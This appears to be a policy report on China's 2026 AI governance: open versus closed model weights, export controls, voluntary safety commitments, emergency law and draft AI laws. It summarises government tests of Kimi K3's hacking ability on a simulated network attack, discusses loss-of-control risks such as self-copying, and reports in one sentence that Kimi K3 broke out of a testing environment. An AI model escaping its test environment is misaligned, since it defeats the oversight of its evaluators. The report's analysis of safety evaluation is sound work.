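| 16 October 2026 | The ministries publish Announcement 48 | |
| Early November 2026 | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published |
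| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max | Private |
| December 2026 | Alibaba releases the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B | Published |

Alibaba was keeping flagship models private at least ten months before anyone reported the ministry's meetings. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described an argument inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish the weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Webster concluded in July that Alibaba's closed model from that spring reflected company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had continued to publish their models' weights.

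Alibaba also has more to gain from closing a model than a start-up does. It runs a large cloud business with its own data centres, so it can serve customers itself. It is also already well known, while a start-up hopes to become so through an open release. Small open models still bring developers to Qwen, and some of them may later pay for the flagship model or rent Alibaba's servers. ByteDance, which makes its money elsewhere and has a huge chatbot audience, has always kept its models closed.

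State pressure is a more plausible influence on Qwen4-Max, which came out a month after the draft. Ding and Anderson mention its release among the signs that companies were reducing the risk of attacks. However, Z.ai also took part in the summer meetings and published GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, and Moonshot released a larger model than Qwen4-Max during the ministry's comment period. Alibaba has little reason under the draft to withhold weights, since an open release would get an automatic licence. Officials could still have influenced the decision privately, because Alibaba needs their goodwill in many other businesses.

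Revenue explains the pattern better than state pressure does, though perhaps not all of it. State pressure would become the more likely explanation if DeepSeek or Moonshot also withheld the weights of its next flagship model, since both have fewer chips to serve users and more to gain from publicity.

### Selling access and keeping the weights

China could choose a middle course between open release and a ban on foreign use by selling access to its best models while keeping the technology at home. Officials were reportedly considering this in July, and under the draft a company can offer a model abroad through an API without an export licence. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, sees Beijing trying to balance international sales against strategic control. An API allows both, because the company can charge for each request, watch for attacks and withdraw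 a dangerous model.

The arrangement lacks most of the advantages claimed for openness. Li Zixuan's American customers would again have to accept an API from China. Their data would leave the country and a foreign company could end the service, which are the problems Zhang and Xu describe for Chinese users of American models. A Chinese scholar who thinks China must not depend on such an arrangement has little reason to expect Japan or Brazil to be comfortable with it.

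It would also use up chips. In the example above, foreign users used about 6,000 H100s, nearly eight times the number a Chinese company may now rent in one set of linked data centres abroad before the supplier needs an American licence. Moonshot would have to serve those users largely from China or turn many of them away. An API would not keep all the know-how in China either, because foreign laboratories could distil a Chinese model from its answers, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing with Claude.

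Washington could also block an API more easily than open weights. Sanctions could cut off payments to Alibaba within days and discourage companies from using Qwen, but they could not remove the model from computers that already hold it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", Lawfare reports, while more than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Kendra Schaefer and her host on the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed how Washington and Beijing were both reducing the opportunities for Chinese models abroad.

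Mixing open and closed releases avoids some of these problems. In April Thorbecke expected Chinese laboratories to move that way, and Alibaba now publishes a small model and sells access to a large one. Foreigners with sensitive data can run the small model themselves, and paying customers get the best model. This suits Alibaba, but it is less attractive to a start-up whose flagship model is its main advertisement and which has few chips to spare for foreign customers. Foreigners' access also becomes less secure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warned that state support for open weights might not last. After the October draft, an opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), observed that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could.

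Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed at the court's roundtable in May that models be sorted into three tiers by what they can do and how sensitive they are. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it. Strategic and frontier technology would face a security assessment and real export controls, and technology at the core of national security would normally stay closed. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the same idea to the public.

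Chen's scheme targets the danger more closely than an API-only policy, because it lets harmless models out and holds back a few. It is also stricter than the ministry's draft, which would automatically let out even the largest models if their developers published them. But officials would have to decide which tier each model belongs in. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that they will get some of these decisions wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, and that a model wrongly let out will spread around the world.

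## Who tests for dangerous capabilities and decides on release

Sorting models by how dangerous they are, as Chen Bing suggests, would require someone to test them before release. No Chinese regulation clearly gives anyone that job. If a company suspects that its new model could help hackers, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control, the company itself decides what to test and whether to release the model. Officials have ways to stop the company, but most of these ways work only if it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, an emergency has begun, or its managers heed a private warning.

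### What companies must do and what they may ignore

Chinese documents on AI *anquan* (safety or security) range from binding laws to promises that nobody enforces. The table shows the main kinds.

| Kind of rule | Main example | What it covers | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Interim Measures for generative AI | Assessment and filing before a public launch in China, mostly about content | The CAC can keep the service off the market |
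| Law | Emergency Response Law | A general duty to look for hazards and report them | Fines or closure, if a serious emergency follows |
| Recommended standard | GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 risks, which do not include weapons or loss of control | Probably trouble with the filing |
| Official guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No penalty |
| Company pledge | AI Safety Commitments | Safety tests before release | No formal penalty |
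| Informal instruction | Private meetings with regulators | Whatever officials raise | Depends on what the company needs from them |

The dangers that most worry frontier researchers thus appear mainly in the least binding documents. Announcement 48 would change this for hacking by banning exports of some AI that writes malicious code. Its entries on AI don't seem to include a test for biological danger or loss of control.

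Informal instructions may matter more than anything else in the table, but they leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for a test or what result they would have accepted. There seems to be no publicly known case of officials blocking a frontier model because of its capabilities.

Officials acted quickly on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry also warned, through its database of software flaws, that an attacker could take over the agent. The restrictions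 applied to who could use the agent at work, after it was already public.

On 16 October 2026, the day the ministries published Announcement 48, Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, that called in general terms for stronger assessment of AI risks, with different measures for different industries. Lianhe Zaobao's report on the meeting does not name an agency to carry out the assessments.

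### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and published a revised version with CNCERT a year later. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding guidance that divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its applications, and those that affect society. It also grades risks by where and on what scale people use a system, and by how intelligent it is.

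The revised framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. One is that a person could get weapons-related knowledge out of a model. The Carnegie Endowment, which Zhang and colleagues cite, highlights a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Carnegie interprets this as official recognition that models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

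The other meaning is that the AI system itself might evade its makers, acquire resources and copy itself. The 2025 revision added "prevent loss of control" to the governance principles and called for more agreement on a joint response to the danger. Filtering training data could address the first problem without addressing the second, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens could still copy itself to another server.

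The framework also acknowledges that people may misuse open-source models, but it doesn't forbid companies from publishing them. The framework has influence mainly because TC260 also writes standards. In January 2025 the committee released a draft plan for a full set of AI safety standards based on the framework. Chinese regulators often start with guidance and later make parts of it binding, but not always. For example, the committee left the passage on weapons and self-copying out of the filing standard.

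TC260 completed its guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI services in the same month as the revised framework. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic monitoring of what users type and what the model answers. The guidelines suit a company that runs its own chatbot, but Moonshot cannot monitor what people type into copies of Kimi that they run on their own servers.

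### The Chinese institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025 as a network of existing research bodies and has no legal power to demand a model from a company or block a release. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference where companies updated their safety commitments.

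The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, has done more detailed work on thresholds. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" threshold needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If a model crosses a "red line", the risk is unacceptable, and the developer may have to restrict further development or public release.

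The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers would look for these dangers at three stages. Before training, they would predict the model's abilities from its planned size and computation. They would test the finished model before release, then monitor it in use.

One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework suggests testing for this with two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. These tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but a high score does not prove that the model would help an amateur in a real laboratory. The red line is also open to interpretation, because even a library lowers some barriers. Since the framework is voluntary, the developer decides how much help is too much.

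CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, also evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of its November 2025 report. Among other things, its researchers looked at how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. This is close to what a frontier safety test should measure, and it shows that a state-linked body has at least some of the skills needed. But the tests were done for a research report, and a high-risk rating did not oblige the developer to do anything.

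The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead the World Internet Conference report of November 2026. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. The results could lead a developer to add safeguards, limit use or postpone release. The report sets no numerical thresholds. Its writing group notes that the conclusions do not represent any institution's position, so being listed as a contributor does not commit Tencent to the recommendations.

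Many other countries share China's problem. The report also assesses how ready 24 countries are for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August. Most did well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical testing and on checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### What the companies promised

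Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models for safety before releasing them, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. The tests were to include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

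In the July 2025 version, the companies agreed to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to weapons and hacking. Five more companies signed. In the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote, neither version sets a threshold above which a company must hold a model back. A company could find in testing that a model is very good at breaking into networks, release the model anyway, and still claim to have kept its commitments.

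Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, had already made a stricter promise. They were among 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published their frameworks when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

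Companies may do more testing than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. A Concordia AI survey found published results from only three of 13 Chinese developers. Companies can have good reasons to keep details private, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. They could still publish which dangers they tested for, who did the tests and whether the results delayed the release.

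### Decisions on release in 2026

Tencent and Moonshot released Hunyuan 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking abilities, while Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. If Tencent or Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, their models should be less useful to an attacker even after someone downloads them and strips out the refusals, but the models could also be worse at repairing software. Ding and Anderson write that the recent models are better at defence, which would be good if independent tests confirm it. Z.ai's warnings gave defenders time to fix particular weaknesses but did not address flaws that someone might later find with GLM-5.3.

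Outsiders can check only part of this. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public, so testers can measure how well it writes attack code, compare it with the earlier Kimi K3, and retrain it on hacking material to see how easily the ability comes back. But they can't tell from the weights alone exactly which data Moonshot removed, or how capable the model was before. None of the three companies seems to have published results from before and after its changes.

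A closed model such as Qwen4-Max is harder to examine. Outsiders can send it requests, but they see only the combined output of the model and Alibaba's filters, and they cannot retrain the model. If it refuses to write an exploit, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. The filter would be enough protection while the weights stay on Alibaba's servers, but anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

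### How foreign institutes tested Kimi K3

Some of the best public evidence on a Chinese model's hacking ability comes from foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They published their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

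One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The stages go from triggering the flaw and crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over the target.

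Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. Neither reached the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers on four connected sub-networks. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model a way into the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten.

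One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate were 10 percent and each attempt independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A real company would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a path that its designers had deliberately left open. On a real network, the first few failed attempts might alert the security staff. UK AISI / CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

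The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities. The scores therefore compare what the models can do and do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them, because the American companies' customers would face those safeguards.

CAISI also places models on a single scale of hacking ability. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' positions are based on more tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese and American models have both improved on this scale since early 2025, but the Chinese models are still behind.

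UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once the weights were public, using the same tests it had used on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These include simulated networks and short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Ding and Anderson say that Kimi K3 broke out of one of UK AISI's testing environments, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

The joint assessment covered only hacking, so it provides no information about biological weapons and little about loss of control. It also had no legal effect on Moonshot. A Chinese regulator could have read it before the planned release of the weights and decided that one success in ten was too many, or that a model so far behind the American ones added little danger. Moonshot published the weights, and nobody has reported that any official made either judgement.

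### A proposal for binding safety policies

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, want China to require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, sets thresholds, and commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses one. Several American companies have voluntarily adopted such policies.

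Suppose a company in Hangzhou used the simulated network described above. It might decide that if a model completes the attack in more than half of its attempts, it will offer the model only through an API and tell the authorities first. Under that rule, it could publish the weights of a model like Kimi K3, which succeeded in one attempt out of ten, but not those of a model that succeeded in six or seven. The numbers are only an illustration, and a cautious company might choose a much lower threshold because attackers can retry. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents managers from moving it after they have spent heavily on training and want to launch.

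Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on catastrophes, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They compare safety policies to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that limit the damage. They connect this idea to the four phases of the emergency system that Chinese officials already use for earthquakes and epidemics. The table lists some of their suggestions and adds what each phase could achieve for a model whose weights are already public.

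| Phase | What Zhang and colleagues suggest | If the weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set thresholds and safeguards; share information on threats; open a channel between developers and government | Too late to withhold them |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test regularly; watch for suspicious requests; watch data centres for AI copying itself | The developer cannot see how other people use their copies |
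| Response and rescue | Fix the model; suspend or restrict access; report the incident | The developer can warn victims but not withdraw the copies |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise policies; hold exercises | Useful for the next model |

The safety of an open model therefore depends almost entirely on prevention. The proposal would be easier to apply to ByteDance, which keeps its models on its own servers, than to DeepSeek or Moonshot. It could also cover models used only inside a company, which matters because a model could escape control before anyone files or publishes it.

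The strongest argument for making these policies compulsory is that companies easily drop voluntary ones. Zhang and colleagues point to the missing Seoul frameworks and to Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on the filing standard, but its pass marks would not transfer directly to tests for dangerous capabilities. The standard accepts a model when 90 percent of its answers to risky questions are acceptable. That may be reasonable for insults or misleading advertising, but a model that gave useful instructions for making a pathogen one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. Testers would also need to measure how much a model adds to what people can already learn from books and search engines, which usually means watching people try a task with and without it.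 Such studies are slower and more expensive than marking 1,000 answers.

Another objection comes from the Chinese idea of "agile governance". Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and his colleagues have argued that bureaucracies are inherently slow to respond to new technology and should match their tools to the type of risk. A fixed threshold could be out of date within months. Safety policies partly meet this objection because companies write the details and can revise them, but a company could also raise its threshold just before a launch. To guard against this, a regulator would have to approve changes or at least be told about them first.

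### What emergency law allows

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to Zhang and colleagues. In June 2026 the State Council released a plan to modernise the emergency system by 2030, but Xinhua's summary, *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030*, covers workplace accidents and natural disasters and doesn't mention any AI hazard.

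The Emergency Response Law, which underlies the system, has even less on AI. Revised in 2024, it covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It mentions AI once, in Article 56, as a technology that can help with emergency response. The law might still apply to an AI disaster that took one of these four forms. An epidemic from an engineered virus would be a public health emergency even if its makers had used AI to learn how to produce it, and a cyberattack that caused a factory explosion could probably count as an accident.

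Some of the law's general duties could apply to a laboratory before anything went wrong. Article 35 requires every organisation to look regularly for hazards, take precautions and follow the rules for reporting possible emergencies to the local authorities. Article 33 requires local governments to register and inspect sources of danger that could easily lead to a disaster, accident or epidemic, and to order the organisations responsible to take precautions. The legislators plainly had physical sites in mind, although an official could argue that a very capable model is such a source. Article 36, which requires detailed emergency plans from particular industries, lists mines, smelters, builders and handlers of hazardous materials, but not software companies. Nothing in the law sets out how to test a model or how dangerous it would have to be to count as a source of danger.

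The government's powers are much clearer once an emergency has begun. It can restrict the use of equipment, close premises, halt business activities that might make the harm worse, and demand information from companies. In an incident that threatens social order, officials can also control the electricity supply in a particular area, which seems to let them switch off a data centre.

If a company neglects required precautions and a fairly serious emergency follows, officials can suspend its business, revoke its permits and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) in the worst cases. These fines are small for a frontier laboratory like DeepSeek, which has raised billions of dollars, and a suspension would hurt it far more.

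China's legislature amended the law on 6 November 2026, but the change did not concern AI. It replaced one phrase in Article 29, so that the duty to draw up plans for building the emergency system now applies to departments at provincial level and above, instead of county level and above. The change took effect the same day under Presidential Order No. 90. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists it among amendments to 15 laws and also reports that legislators ratified an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, so a reader could easily connect the two.

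The proposal for compulsory safety policies therefore fits the phases of emergency law better than the powers that law grants. The government would need a new regulation or a chapter in the promised AI law to make such policies binding. The CAC could add dangerous-capability tests to its filing procedure more quickly, but a company that only publishes weights does not have to file. The commerce ministry would see those releases under its draft export controls, but it plans to license them automatically and has proposed no safety test. Unless the rules change, a company like Moonshot could publish a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3 without showing any official a test result.

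## What researchers, lawyers and the public can influence

People outside the Chinese government can try to influence AI rules through committees, public consultations, draft laws and lawsuits. Officials decide whom to listen to and rarely explain what changed their minds. Companies seem to have the most influence, legal scholars somewhat less and the general public very little.

### Committees, consultations and conferences

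Experts have their strongest role in ethics review. Universities and companies first review their own research, and outside experts then check high-risk projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The high-risk list includes highly autonomous decision-making and technology that can mobilise public opinion, so it could cover some work on frontier models. Xue Lan's national expert committee only advises ministries, which may ignore its advice.

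Companies and research institutes also help write technical documents. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that officials drafted the second AI Safety Governance Framework with research organisations and leading enterprises. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud similarly helped draft the filing standard, which gave them some influence over the tests their own chatbots have to pass.

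Anyone can comment on draft rules during a public consultation. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft rules about data for AI. Under the text that IT之家 reprints, a company that builds a model and later learns that some of the training data broke the rules would face any legal penalty but could keep its rights in the model. AI companies have reason to support this provision, while authors whose books ended up in the data have reason to object. Cities also hold consultations, and in July Merits & Tree listed draft AI regulations open for comment in Xiamen and in Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

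Some scholars have access to the legislature. Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, is also a deputy to the National People's Congress, and he and several other deputies submitted proposals for an AI law. Geopolitechs reports that the Congress reposted an article about them on its website.

Conferences give academics a chance to influence regulators, but academics can also help regulators persuade the public. In June 2025 two bureaus of the CAC organised a forum on internet law in Hefei with Beijing Normal University, according to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025). When the CAC published its draft rules on human-like AI that December, its WeChat account carried an article by Lin Wei, president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. He praised the draft as forward-looking and precise, according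 to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services*.

### Why the 2023 rules became milder

Officials relaxed the generative AI rules between April and July 2023, which is still the best-documented change after a consultation. The timing suggests that the comments mattered, but at least two other events in those three months may also have contributed.

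One reason the rules changed between the April and July versions was that more bodies were involved in drafting them. Kawashima (2025) points out in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* that the CAC published the April version alone, while seven bodies signed the July one. The six new signatories included the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, which all have to promote economic growth as well as maintain order. The other reason was probably lobbying, since large technology companies have sometimes persuaded officials to change draft policies.

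The CAC does not seem to have published the comments it received, so nobody outside can match a deleted sentence to the person who objected to it. We know only that the text became milder after outsiders commented and the economic ministries joined. Comments may work best when a powerful ministry already agrees with them.

### The scholars' draft laws

While officials work on a national AI law without a published timetable, scholars have written several drafts of their own. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first in August 2023. DigiChina translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A group around Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published a rival draft in March 2024, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence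 Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A team at Zhejiang University has also written a proposal, which Caixin covered on 16 October 2026.

The two older drafts differ most over who would be in charge and whether a laboratory would need permission.

| | CASS, version 1.0 | Zhang Linghan's group |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing ministries, each in its own field, with a national coordinating mechanism |
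| Licence | Needed for anything on a "negative list", before research and development begins | Needed only where another law or regulation requires one |
| Large general-purpose models | An independent supervisory body with mainly outside members; a yearly public report | Registration and a yearly risk assessment above a size that the draft leaves open |
| Open source | Encouraged, with no exemption | Free and open-source AI is outside the law |
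| Liability for harm | Developers and providers that breach their duties pay unless they prove they were not at fault | Providers of "critical AI" pay unless they prove they were not at fault; other providers pay if they breached their duties |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

Suppose Alibaba wanted to train a successor to Qwen4-Max and keep the weights private. Under the CASS draft, the National AI Office could put such models on the negative list. Alibaba would then have to apply before starting, show that a Chinese citizen was in charge and submit a safety assessment. The office would have ten working days to check the papers and up to 55 days to decide, about ten weeks in all. If a later improvement changed the model's risks, Alibaba would have to apply again.

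Under the other draft, Alibaba could begin training without permission. Once officials told it that its model was critical AI, it would have seven working days to register. It would also need a safety department, an emergency plan and a named person responsible for protection, and officials could carry out random inspections. The CASS draft, by contrast, would let the state decide whether training may begin. The present filing system does not, because a company files a model only after training it.

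The difference is even greater for an open release by Moonshot. The CASS office could require a permit for it, but Zhang Linghan's group would exempt free and open-source AI, even from the extra duties for large models. The group's draft does not define "free and open-source", so Moonshot's commercial licence raises the same doubt as under the export proposal. A separate article would shield open-source developers from liability when someone else breaks the law with an AI system built on their model. The makers of closed models would share liability if they knew or should have known about the misuse and did nothing.

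The exemption would help small developers who give away useful software, but it is hard to defend for the largest models because nobody can recall their weights once they are released.

The second draft would also give officials at provincial level or above the unusual power to appoint another organisation to take over a data centre if its operation posed significant risks or its operator could no longer run it. A laboratory renting servers there could suddenly have to deal with a different operator.

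A single office would at least settle which ministry regulates AI. But ministries would have to give up powers to it, and the leadership has so far avoided putting all of AI under one official. The second draft would require less reorganisation, which may make it easier to adopt. Cheng Ying, who helped write it, works at CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, so some of these scholars are not strictly outside government.

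The CASS group has kept revising its text. The second version, which government advisers and one company helped write, kept the negative list, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports that it also added detail on open source. An April 2025 update recommended clearer fair-use rules for training open-source models on other people's work and a stronger "safe harbour" to limit AI providers' liability when their services infringe someone's rights, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the licences and includes a safe harbour. Companies would probably like the recent additions more than the original draft.

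Authors from both groups debated an AI law in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). The journal's editors noted that scholars still disagreed widely about the law's aims, structure and rules. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation lump together systems with very different abilities and uses. It proposes regulating each system according to how well its abilities and judgement suit its task.

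Scholars' drafts sometimes shape the official bill, but they can also sit unused for years. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* gives the example of personal data. A government office asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to work on the subject, and the team finished a draft in 2005, but the legislature didn't pass the Personal Information Protection Law until 2021.

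### What prominent advisers want

Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the Chinese experts best known abroad for their views on AI risk. Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Xue is a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, is also at Tsinghua. None of them has published a full plan for dividing authority over Chinese frontier models among the ministries, but their public positions differ somewhat.

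Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the United Nations should be central to governing AI. Xue and Zhang signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. They asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that officials would know about the most capable systems and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. Registration would give the state an earlier role than it has now. Xue's support for it shows that his idea of "agile governance" can include government oversight of companies.

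Such statements have no legal force, but they can supply terms that officials and other researchers later use. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report cites the Beijing statement when discussing "red lines", which are abilities such as unauthorised self-copying and help with making weapons. It also cites an April 2026 statement from the same series of scientific meetings, which warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

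Zeng led the programme behind the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include Xue, Zhang and Zhang Linghan. The report comes closer than any single speech to showing what these experts might agree on. But its disclaimer covers individuals as well as institutions, so none of them is committed to every recommendation.

### The World Internet Conference's assessment

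The report covers 24 countries: 13 rich, eight upper-middle-income (including China) and three poorer. The writing group rated each country on 22 indicators in six areas. The table shows how often the ratings in each area reached the top two grades, which stand for "relatively stable arrangements", and which arrangement was rarest.

| Area | Ratings in the top two grades | Rarest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
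| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity (6) |
| International cooperation and training | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reports of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over how systems are deployed (5) |
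| Accountability, including open models | 27% | Oversight of data, supply chains and open source (5) |

Governments have found it easier to write standards than to control what companies deploy, and 16 of the 24 countries write standards fairly reliably. Public participation, media oversight and AI literacy are graded together as a single indicator, on which nearly 40 percent of the countries reached the top two grades. The combined grade can hide large differences among the three, because a government can run excellent courses on AI while preventing journalists from criticising it.

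Relying on public information creates a similar problem, because a country with an impressive published plan may score better than one whose inspectors work competently but disclose little. The writing group sensibly warns against using the results to rank countries.

Its main recommendation is that each party's responsibilities should match its "actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications", its access to information and its ability to respond. Governments would set requirements and coordinate the response to major incidents, while companies would test their models, keep records and fix problems. Research institutions would check the companies' claims. The public would report harm and take part in oversight, but the report does not propose giving it a vote on which models should exist.

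For a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, most of the responsibility would fall on Alibaba, because it controls the weights, the filters and the customers' accounts. A hospital that installs a copy of one of Moonshot's open models decides what data the model can see and whether a doctor has to approve its answers, so the hospital would be responsible for those choices. But Moonshot alone decides what to test before release and whether to publish the model, so it should remain responsible for those decisions. This makes the principle stricter than the open-source exemption proposed by Zhang Linghan's group. The report also suggests releasing open models in stages, according to their abilities and the risk of misuse.

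The principle is harder to apply to officials. If a regulator privately tells a company to withhold a model, the regulator has exercised control and should share the responsibility. But without a public record, nobody outside the meeting could hold the regulator to account.

### What people can take to court

Chinese courts give citizens some power over AI companies. According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*, the court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles apply existing laws because China has no AI law.

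If a chatbot produces false and damaging claims about a teacher, she can notify the company with initial evidence and proof of her identity. If the company fails to act promptly, she can sue it for the harm. If she can show that waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, she can also ask a court to order the company to stop providing the service involved. These rules are in the Chinese text published by Mondaq.

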